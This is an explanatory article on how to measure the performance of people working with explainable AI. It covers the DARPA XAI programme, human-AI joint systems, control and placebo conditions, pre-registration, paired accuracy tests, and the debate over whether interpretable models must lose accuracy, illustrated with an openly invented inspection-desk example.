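# How to measure the performance of people working with explainable AI

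## The AI alone, the person alone and the two together

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that builds systems that give reasons for their outputs that a person can follow. An explainable image classifier, for example, labels a photograph and shows what in the photograph led to the label. Developers build such systems mainly for people who must make decisions based on the output, such as a doctor reading a scan or an analyst sorting surveillance footage. There are two ways to test such a system. An engineer can run it on cases with known answers and count its errors, or an experimenter can have people do their work with it and count the errors in the finished work. The two counts can differ, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have objected since at least 1985 to using the first as a substitute for the second.

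### What an explanation adds to an output

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an explainable system as one that can show its user why it produced an output, where it is strong and weak, and how it is likely to behave on future cases. Users need the last two, which concern the system as a whole rather than a single output, to guess in advance which cases it will get wrong.

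Gunning's (2017) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use a picture of a cat to compare a conventional classifier with an explainable one. The conventional classifier outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93, and the user doesn't know why it chose that label over another or when it fails. The explainable one also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and points to a feature in the image. The user can check these against the picture, and if it shows no whiskers, the label is suspect even if the probability is high.

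The explained version of a system gives reasons for its outputs, and the unexplained version is the same system without those reasons. The unexplained version is the baseline, so if people do just as well with it, the explanations have not improved their work.

Whether the two versions give the same answers depends on how the developers produce the explanations. Gunning and Aha list three strategies. In model induction, a second program treats the finished AI as a black box and experiments with its inputs and outputs to infer a simpler model that approximates it, so the AI's answers don't change. In deep explanation, developers modify a neural network so that it learns features a person can interpret. The third strategy replaces the network with a more structured model that is easier to read. The last two strategies change the model that produces the answers, so they can change the answers.

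Gunning and Aha say that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain, though their graph of this was not based on measurements. At least one result from the programme went the other way. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation from late in the programme, Turek reported on guided zoom, a technique that compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model acquired in training and corrects some wrong answers. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Developers therefore cannot assume that explanations will lower the AI's own score or leave it unchanged. Each version needs a capability check, which tests the AI's outputs with no person involved.

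### Why the pair has a score of its own

A joint system is a person and an AI system doing a task together, judged by the result they produce as a pair. The AI produces an output for a case. The person sees the output, with or without an explanation, and may also look at the case before accepting or overriding the output. The experimenter scores the final decision. The capability check records only the AI's output.

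The gap between the two scores comes from reliance, meaning whether the person follows the AI's output. Someone who followed every output would reproduce the AI's score, and someone who ignored every output would score as they do alone. Otherwise, the pair's score depends on which outputs the person rejects. Suppose an AI answers 94 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly and the person overturns five of its answers. The pair gets 99 right if all five answers were wrong, but only 89 if all five were correct. The AI's score is 94 either way, so testing the AI alone could not distinguish these two people. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

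This way of thinking is older than modern machine learning. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) contrasted their approach with earlier studies of people and machines, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. The field they founded grew largely out of industrial control, particularly nuclear power. Baxter's 2011 handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, lists accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979 among the problems that prompted it. The field's basic unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system. Baxter counts a person using an artefact, or a group of two people, as a joint cognitive system, but a person alone as only a cognitive system. The purpose of the analysis determines the system's boundary. An analyst interested in what leaves a factory might include an inspector, the inspector's software and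 a colleague who rechecks every rejected part.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to the expert systems of the day, which offered a solution to a problem and left a human user to accept or reject it. Their builders took "system" to mean the machine and judged it effective if its solutions were usually correct. Woods proposed that "system" should mean the human and the machine together, and that an effective system should outperform either alone. Later researchers call this kind of gain synergy.

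Woods doubted the usual design, in which the machine offers a solution and the user has no practical option except to accept or reject it. The user then has to filter out bad solutions, and their success depends on how well they can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how much evidence they demand before rejecting one. Very little was known about either at the time. Because the user is also responsible for the outcome, Woods thought people would tend to reject everything or accept everything, so that either the machine or the person would contribute nothing. Citing models of an automated alarm followed by a human decision-maker, Woods concluded that a badly coupled pair can do worse than the machine by itself. The same models also showed large gains in some configurations, depending on how readily the machine raised an alarm and on the user's workload and monitoring strategy.

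As part of the DARPA programme, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, models in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong predictions. Turek reports that a person using the tool outperformed the automated detection systems available in September 2020, though he gives no scores for the comparison.

### An invented inspection desk

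A made-up example shows how the scores can differ. An inspection desk in a factory receives 100 defective parts and 900 sound ones. The true state of every part is already known, so each decision can be marked right or wrong. The desk tries five conditions, which are the set-ups that the experiment compares. A miss is a defective part that the desk passes as fine, and a false alarm is a sound part that it flags as defective.

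| Condition (invented figures) | Defects caught, of 100 | Misses | False alarms, of 900 | Parts judged correctly | Inspector's time per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 70 | 30 | 90 | 88.0% | 30 seconds |
| Unexplained AI alone | 85 | 15 | 45 | 94.0% | no inspector |
| Explained AI alone | 83 | 17 | 47 | 93.6% | no inspector |
| Inspector with unexplained AI | 80 | 20 | 50 | 93.0% | 20 seconds |
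| Inspector with explained AI | 90 | 10 | 50 | 94.0% | 26 seconds |

The percentage includes both kinds of correct decision. The inspector alone catches 70 defective parts and passes 810 sound ones, for a total of 880 correct decisions out of 1,000. The explained AI does slightly worse by itself than the unexplained one because the example assumes that the developers changed the model to make it explainable.

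Which system is best depends on the measure. The inspector with the explained AI catches the most defects, and the unexplained AI alone raises the fewest false alarms. These two judge the same share of parts correctly. Of the conditions with an inspector, the one with the unexplained AI is the fastest.

### The DARPA programme

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and closed it in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the goal as helping end users to better understand, trust and manage AI systems. Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. The teams worked on two sorts of problem. In one, an analyst receives items that an algorithm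 has picked out of masses of video, images and text, and must decide which to report. In the other, an operator reviews what an autonomous vehicle or aircraft did and decides which tasks to delegate to it next.

The evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe separated the AI's score from the people's results. One category was the machine-learning model's performance, to show whether it had improved or degraded compared with the best systems without explanations. The other, explanation effectiveness, covered the quality of the explanation against set criteria and the user's satisfaction, understanding of the system, success at the task, and ability to know when to trust the system. Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation is only as good as the help it gives, so measuring it requires experiments with people, although an automatic score for explainability would be convenient.

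Those experiments were to compare four conditions: the system without its explanations, the system with them, the system with partial explanations, and a conventional state-of-the-art system as a control. None of these conditions had people do the task without AI, so the experiments could show what explanations added but not whether people needed the AI at all.

According to Turek, the programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants in total, of whom about 10,800 worked through the experiment unsupervised and 1,900 with a researcher guiding them. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could get in the way, neither of which a survey of preferences would have shown.

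### Three levels of performance

The psychology team advised the programme on what to measure. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), urged evaluators to test the human-machine work system as well as the AI and the users. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) had already divided performance into three levels, and the revised version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps them.

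At the level of the primary task, the evaluator measures whether the work got done, for example whether images were sorted correctly or people were found in a search-and-rescue exercise. The score may be the number of successes within a fixed time or the number of tasks completed per hour. Every column of the inspection-desk table measures performance at this level.

At the user level, experimenters measure what the person has learned about the AI. They can show the inspector a new part, ask what the AI will output, and record the hits, misses and false alarms in the predictions and how long each prediction takes. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using unusual cases as well as typical ones, and asking users to explain the AI's output on the unusual ones.

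Evaluation at the work-system level covers more than efficiency. It includes controllability, the extent to which a person can bring about an intended result, and correctability, how easily the person can correct the machine's output. An evaluator can also compare output with current practice, or count how many cases a new user must work through to reach a satisfactory standard. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test may be how hard it is to get prospective users to adopt the system. They also warn that a system that raises efficiency may not make for a contented workplace. For example, an inspector rushed to check a part every 20 seconds might maintain good performance figures but then resign, and a test lasting one afternoon would record only the figures.

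The 2018 version says that evaluators cannot "neatly" separate the evaluation of the AI from that of the user or of the whole human-machine system; the 2023 version replaces "neatly" with "entirely". A result measured at one level often has its cause at another. If the inspector predicts the AI's outputs badly, the explanations may be poor, or the AI may be erratic and hard for anyone to predict. If the pair misses defects, the AI may have missed them first, or the inspector may have overruled a correct warning.

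Measuring performance at one level does not necessarily show how well the others perform. In a study of example-based explanations for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's behaviour better than they could predict the condition. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) cites a 1988 experiment which found that people can run a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even wrongly. Some work on explainable AI had used task performance to measure how well users understood the system, and the paper recommends that researchers test that assumption before relying on it.

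### Measures and metrics

Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish a measure from a metric, two words that people often use interchangeably. A measure is a scale for recording performance, and a metric is the threshold on that scale that counts as good enough. The same measure can need different metrics in different applications. In their example, the measure is a surgeon's success rate. A specialist in carpal tunnel syndrome, a common and treatable compression of a nerve in the wrist, might well be in trouble with a rate below 90%, while a spinal surgeon with a rate of 90% would be considered extraordinary.

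The 2018 paper has "Metrics" in its title but covers measures and offers no metrics. It argues that defining a measure tells an evaluator how to take a reading but not what the reading means: "Metrics come from policy." The 2023 version, which has "Measures" in its title instead, adds that when a work system reaches 95%, the few remaining errors may be the most damaging ones. Reliability, meaning how rarely and how mildly a system fails across cases, people and conditions, is therefore separate from the average score and may need its own threshold.

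The share of defects caught, such as 80 out of 100, measures performance at an inspection desk. Whether 80 is enough depends on whether the parts go into reading lamps or aircraft brakes, and the firm responsible for the parts has to set the threshold.

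## Deciding what to compare and what counts as success

A firm can use a threshold such as 80 defects in 100 to judge whether a result is good enough, but not to find out what produced it. If an inspector catches 90 defects with an AI that explains its answers, the cause could be the inspector's own skill, the AI's answers, the explanations, or the extra care people take when they have more to read. To separate these causes, the evaluator has to compare several conditions that differ in one respect at a time. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand which difference would count as success, because a test with several conditions and measures will usually contain at least one favorable comparison.

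### The conditions

A full test has six conditions:

- the person alone, or whatever the current practice is
- the unexplained version of the AI alone
- the explained version of the AI alone
- the person with the unexplained version
- the person with the explained version
- the person with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no useful information about the case

The person alone is the right baseline only if people currently work alone. If two inspectors already check every part, the new system would replace that arrangement, and a comparison with a single inspector would exaggerate the benefit.

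The two AI-alone conditions require few resources and check the AI's capability on the same cases that the people see. For the other four, the evaluator assigns people at random so that the better inspectors don't all end up with the same version.

### What each difference shows

The table uses the share of parts judged correctly at the invented inspection desk, which had no placebo condition.

| Difference | Invented desk, in points | What it shows | What goes wrong without the second condition |
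|---|---|---|---|
| Explained pair minus person alone | +6.0 | Augmentation: whether the AI and its explanations together help the person | Nobody can tell whether the work needs an AI |
| Explained pair minus unexplained pair | +1.0 | Value of the explanation | The explanations get the credit for the AI's answers |
| Explained pair minus explained AI alone | +0.4 | Whether the person improves on this AI | A person who makes the AI's results worse can look like a success |
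| Explained pair minus unexplained AI alone | 0.0 | Whether the pair beats the simplest automated alternative | The firm may pay for inspectors and explanations that add no correct decisions |
| Explained AI alone minus unexplained AI alone | −0.4 | What the developers' changes did to the AI's answers | A weaker model can hide the benefit of a good explanation |
| Explained pair minus placebo pair | not tested | Whether the content of the explanation matters | The effect of having something to read passes for the effect of the reasons |

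A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure, a gain of 6.0 points. But the inspector with the unexplained AI scores 5.0 points more than the inspector alone, so most of the gain comes from the AI's answers. Synergy is the pair's gain over the better of its two members working alone. If the AI working alone is the explained one, synergy is 0.4 points, or four more correct decisions in 1,000. That synergy disappears if the firm could run the unexplained AI by itself.

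The 1.0 points also need careful interpretation, because the explained version runs on a changed model, so the two pairs differ in the AI's answers as well as in the explanations. To separate the two effects, the desk would have to add a condition in which inspectors see the changed model's answers without the explanations.

Real results can change sign in the same way. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about a review of 106 experiments, reports scores for spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The pair did 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone, a loss that would not show up without an AI-alone condition. In classifying bird images, the pair beat both, scoring 90% against 81% for people and 73% for the AI.

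### An experiment that needed its middle condition

The hotel example shows the problem with not measuring how the AI performs alone. Another mistake is to leave out people who use the AI without explanations, and an experiment from January 2020 shows how easily that could happen. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read 50 short descriptions of individuals and made a yes-or-no prediction about each. Half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using data from COMPAS, a tool that assigns risk scores to defendants. The other half predicted whether someone in US census data had a high or low income.

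Within each half, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an if-then rule listing the few facts about the individual that were enough to determine the AI's prediction. Guessing would have scored 50%. On the cases participants saw, the AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction with an explanation were more accurate than people with no AI (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the conditions had the same effect). But people who saw only the prediction were also more accurate than people with no AI (p < 0.01), and the two groups with AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the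 prediction-only group, it would have been reasonable, but wrong, to infer that explanations improved people's decisions.

The researchers also knew how accurate the AI alone had been on each participant's 50 cases. Of the 200 people who had an AI, only 14 beat it, and four of those 14 had explanations. The other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

The result is limited because the participants were not experts, the AI systems were small classifiers unlike current models, and the median participant finished in 18 minutes. The groups were also too small to detect a modest benefit. Individual scores in one group had a standard deviation of 9.24 points. With that much variation and 50 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly four points either way, so the experiment would probably have missed a one-point gain like the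 one explanations produce at the inspection desk.

### Placebo explanations

Comparing an AI that explains its answers with one that doesn't shows whether adding explanations had an effect, but not whether their content did. A person who sees a paragraph under every answer may slow down, feel reassured or pay more attention, whatever the paragraph contains. A placebo explanation is meant to produce these effects without the information a real explanation gives.

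The idea of placebo explanations comes from social psychology. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience was small. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies of explanations still used no explanation as their baseline. It also reported a proposal to use placebos instead, to offset people's favourable attitude towards explanations in general.

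Researchers can make a placebo explanation in several ways. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to online participants with an AI assistant that recommended moves. For one puzzle, the placebo was "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew because the assistant had recommended the move. The real explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". For images, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a control group who saw a map of the parts of a picture that stand out to the eye, regardless of what the AI had relied on. Researchers can also show people an explanation from a different case, but this is a less neutral placebo than an empty sentence because the mismatched reasons may mislead them.

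The chess experiment also shows how a placebo condition can reveal a flaw in the other conditions. Each puzzle score combined the number of moves and the time taken. After practising with help, participants solved test puzzles without it. Those who had received real explanations scored significantly higher than those who had received placebos, but not significantly higher than those who had received none. Shymanski and colleagues suspect the interface affected the second comparison, because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever the assistant gave an explanation, so people without explanations could move sooner. The real-explanation and placebo groups had the same interruption, so the comparison between them is cleaner.

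Studies that use a placebo should therefore also include the unexplained version. The same researchers' second experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), had 189 people choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits in a series of invented households. They practised on ten scenarios, with one group getting an informative explanation after each, one a placebo and one no explanation, and then did ten more without help. The informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but the evidence that they did better than people with no explanations was weaker (p = 0.073). If the placebo had been the only baseline, the evidence for informative explanations would have looked stronger than it was. The experiment also measured what people had learned, so it cannot show how much explanations help while people are still using the AI.

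### Measuring the result and not the activity

A test can include all six conditions and still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. An evaluator at the inspection desk might count the parts each inspector flags, because software can record flags without anyone knowing which parts are defective. The inspector alone flags 160 parts, of which 70 are defective and 90 are sound. With the explained AI, the inspector flags 140 parts, of which 90 are defective. Counting flags would therefore rank the inspector alone as the most productive condition in the table, even though that condition catches the fewest defects.

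*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gap between activity and result among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. It compared developers who had adopted an AI coding tool with similar developers one year earlier, and measured output at each stage from writing code to publishing software. A commit is a recorded batch of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to review changes before they join the project, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table shows the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises.

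| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +741.3% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% |

An evaluator would find that interactive agents multiplied output by eight if they counted lines of code, but raised it by only a fifth if they counted releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in releases to the work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes, which more code does not speed up. The paper's headline figures are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, but only the commits figure includes a third kind of tool, agents that work without supervision, because those agents cannot publish releases. Without them, the rise in commits is about 140%.

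These were not randomised experiments, and people may adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Adoption during busy periods could explain some of the rise in commits, but probably not most of it.

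Even a release may not be the result that matters. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give. A firm that wants people to use its software should measure use, while a firm that only needs to finish an internal tool might reasonably stop at the release.

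A short experiment often cannot follow the work that far. The evaluator should then measure the last stage the experiment can reach and say which later stages are missing. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns against two common substitutes, which are replacing the real decision with a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer, and asking people what they think of the system. In the Social Security experiment, participants rated the placebos as satisfying as the informative explanations. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests why this can happen, noting that people can feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is patchy or wrong. Satisfaction may matter for other reasons, but it cannot be the main evidence that explanations improve the work.

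### Fixing the plan before the data arrive

The primary outcome is the one measure that decides whether the test succeeded. The evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, as the Social Security experiment shows. The researchers scored the same test answers by error, meaning how many years each chosen age was from the best one, and by the bonus the participant earned, which fell by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error and reached zero at four years. Informative explanations significantly beat no explanations on the bonus (p = 0.036) but not on the error (p = 0.073). The researchers reported both results, but someone who chose the measure afterward could have reported only the bonus and claimed a clear success.

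The same applies to decisions about which data to keep. In the chess experiment, the researchers removed attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371 test attempts. Each rule is sensible, but together they removed 44% of the attempts, and different cut-offs might have changed the results. An evaluator can avoid this doubt by pre-registering the test, which means filing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan should name the primary outcome, the comparisons, the rules for excluding data and the number of participants. The evaluator can still run other analyses and label them exploratory, as Alufaisan and colleagues did with reaction times, for which they had no hypothesis.

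The plan also needs to state the smallest difference that matters, because statistical significance does not measure importance. A gain of a tenth of a point can be significant with enough participants, and a gain of five points may not be with too few. The evaluator has to derive this difference from the work. At the inspection desk, explanations add six seconds per part, or 100 minutes per 1,000 parts, so the smallest gain worth having is the number of additional defects caught per 1,000 parts that would justify 100 minutes of an inspector's time.

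Without such a figure, a test also cannot show that an explanation makes no difference. The chess experiment found no significant difference in satisfaction between the placebo and the real explanations, and Shymanski and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that the two are equally satisfying. But those groups had only 32 and 35 respondents, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

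Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They tested whether written explanations helped a reader judge how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was, with language models standing in for human readers. Beforehand, they chose a range of effects too small to matter, roughly five percentage points either way if the reader is right 40% of the time. They would accept that the explanations made no practical difference only if, given the data, the effect had at least a 95% probability of lying inside that range.

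In the first of their five tasks, readers with the written explanation were right 39.2% of the time, against 35.8% for readers who had only the forecast and the data behind it. Just 34.8% of the probability lay inside the range, so the comparison could establish neither a benefit nor the absence of one. The readers with the explanation also had additional figures, including the forecasting model's past accuracy, and a group who saw those figures without the prose scored 41.7%. The prose may therefore not explain the higher score, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

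Finally, the evaluator has to state in the plan how much loss the firm would tolerate on each outcome, since a system that catches more defects may also raise more false alarms or take longer. The largest acceptable loss on an outcome is its non-inferiority margin, and the test has to show that the true loss is probably smaller than this margin. A statistically insignificant loss is not enough, because a small test can miss a large loss.

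Suppose the inspection desk checks aircraft brakes, and its (invented) plan makes defects caught the primary outcome. Inspectors must catch at least 5 more of every 100 defects when the AI's advice comes with explanations than when it doesn't, with at most 10 more false alarms per 900 sound parts and at most 8 more seconds per part. With explanations, they catch 10 more, raise the same number of false alarms and take 6 seconds longer, so the explained version passes if the test is large enough to rule out chance. The same results would have failed if the plan had required a 2-point gain in the share of parts judged correctly, because that share rose by only 1.0 point.

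## Testing the AI without the person

The cheapest way to look for a loss in performance is to test the AI's own accuracy, because this needs no participants. The evaluator runs the versions with and without explanations on the same set of cases with known answers, saves every output and compares the outputs case by case. If the version with explanations is clearly worse, the developers can fix it before anyone pays people to take part in an experiment.

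### How the explanation was made

SHAP and LIME are two common methods for explaining a finished model. SHAP divides a prediction among the features that went into it, such as a part's weight or the length of a scratch, while LIME fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour around a single case. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that such methods can explain a model without affecting its accuracy. The versions with and without explanations should then give identical outputs on every case, and the evaluator should verify this. Equal accuracy is not enough, because one version could correct ten of the other's errors and make ten new ones. If any output differs, something besides the explanation probably changed, such as the software version or the way the system prepares its input.

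The explanations may be wrong even if the outputs match. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report that the standard LIME software stores two copies of some results, one with the signs reversed. Using the obvious copy inverted every explanation, so features that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They now run the software on a model whose prediction is known to rise with one feature and confirm that the explanation shows a rise.

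Their paper also offers a more general test, rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation alone. They read off the effect that the explanation gives each feature, add up the effects and compare the total with the model's output on new cases. A score of 1 means the total reproduces the output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the model's average output. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When the researchers shuffled the values inside the explanations, every method scored below zero. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because some models combine features in ways that a sum of separate effects cannot express.

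An evaluator should be careful with simpler quality scores. Selbæk and Hammer tested two scores that are higher when an explanation concentrates on a few features, and both usually ranked a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin objects to explanations added afterwards, even when they predict the model's outputs well. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is still wrong in one case out of ten, and one that agrees almost always may still rely on different features. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate the COMPAS risk scores. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

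Developers can avoid this problem by building a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. The explanation is then an exact account of the model, but the evaluator has to measure how much accuracy the new model gains or loses.

A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences. It generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so the reasons can change the answer only if they come before it. Longer text also takes more time and computing power to generate, so the evaluator should record the seconds and the cost per case for each version.

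Small changes to a request can also affect the response. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked language models two medical questions in separate prompts, because the models were less likely to keep to the required multiple-choice format when they received both together. Asking for an explanation as well could have a similar effect.

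Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so an evaluator who runs each version once may mistake this variation for an effect of the explanation. Bean and colleagues collected 60 responses from each model for each of their ten medical scenarios. One safeguard is to run the unexplained version twice and count the cases that the model gets right on one run and wrong on the other. If 20 cases in 1,000 change in this way, then 24 changes between the explained and unexplained versions are hardly more than the model's ordinary variation.

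### What to record

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and it counts every error equally, so the evaluator should also record misses and false alarms separately. Bean and colleagues, whose models judged how urgently a patient needed care, reported overestimates and underestimates separately because the consequences differ. At the invented inspection desk, the explained AI makes only four more errors than the unexplained one, but two of the four would let defective parts leave the factory.

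If the AI attaches a probability to each output, the evaluator should check its calibration, which is how well those probabilities match the results. Of 200 parts that the AI labels defective with a probability of 90%, about 180 should be defective. The evaluator sorts the outputs into bands by probability and compares each band's average probability with its share of correct outputs. Calibration matters because people may use the probability to decide which outputs to check, and an inspector who sees 100% beside a wrong label has little reason to look again. Two versions of the AI can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Selbæk and Hammer describe models made of many decision trees that output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and on one dataset 60% of predictions were at these extremes.

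Finally, the evaluator should break down the results by the groups of cases that matter for the work, such as a part's supplier or a patient's age, and name these groups in the plan.

### Comparing the versions case by case

Both versions must be tested on the same cases, or one may score higher because its cases were easier. Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise, since cases that both versions get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. The table shows how the 1,000 parts at the invented inspection desk divide up.

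| Invented figures | Unexplained AI right | Unexplained AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI right | 926 | 10 |
| Explained AI wrong | 14 | 50 |

Only the 24 parts on which one version was right and the other wrong affect the difference. Call the 14 cases that only the explained version gets wrong *b*, the 10 cases that only the unexplained version gets wrong *c*, and the total number of cases *n*. The calculation has three steps:

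- Loss of accuracy: (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (14 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.4 points
- Standard error, a measure of how much the loss would vary between samples of this size: √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √23.984 / 1,000 = 0.49 points
- 95% interval: 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.49, or about −0.6 to 1.4 points

The data are consistent with anything from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.4 points. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the two versions were equally accurate, 24 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 10 about 54% of the time.

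Suppose the plan set a non-inferiority margin of 1 point. The whole interval would then have to lie below a loss of 1 point, but it extends to 1.4, so the explained version fails the requirement even though it is not significantly worse. It would have passed with a margin of 1.5 points.

Testing more cases would solve this. If the proportions stayed the same, the upper end of the interval would fall just below 1 point at about 2,600 cases. A slightly worse sample of that size would fail, so an evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of passing would need about 5,200 cases, assuming that the true loss is 0.4 points.

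If each version had been tested on a different set of 1,000 parts, the margin of error would have been 2.1 points instead of 1.0. A test with separate sets would have needed nearly five times as many parts per version to match the precision of the paired test.

The test is much weaker for misses, because only 100 of the parts are defective. Suppose the explained version misses five defects that the unexplained version catches, and catches three that the unexplained version misses. The loss is 2 points, but the interval runs from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 7.5. A firm that cares mainly about missed defects needs many more defective parts in its test set, however many sound ones it has.

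The loss can also be much larger in one group than it is overall. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 parts come from a new supplier. Of the 14 errors that only the explained version makes, 12 are on those parts, compared with two of the 10 errors that only the unexplained version makes. The explained version is then 5 points worse on the new supplier's parts and about 0.8 points better on the rest. If the new supplier's share of the orders grows, the overall loss will grow too.

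### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

People disagree about whether a developer should expect to lose any accuracy by making a model explainable. The belief in a trade-off between accuracy and explainability shaped DARPA's programme, which aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. Gunning's slides illustrate the belief with a graph and label its explainability axis "notional".

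Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is necessary. Rudin reproduces a version of the graph from the programme's call for proposals and points out that it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Rudin also argues that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

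Rudin's main claim is that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as a person's age or the length of a cable. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it again improved performance more, and the most accurate models were simple ones built this way. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

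*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

Later comparisons have found that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but the difference was limited. It also describes a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched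 the opaque models it was tested against on two datasets. Its developers ran the tests themselves, and they took the scores of some other models from papers that used a different procedure.

Selbæk and Hammer's results favour the opaque models. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four opaque models scored 0.917 on average over the real datasets, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. A predictor they built from SHAP explanations alone scored 0.895. They argue that a firm could keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of the information the interpretable one would have given.

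The comparison used fixed datasets, so it doesn't refute Rudin, whose largest gains came from repeatedly interpreting and cleaning the data. Selbæk and Hammer say they have not settled the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest a decision.

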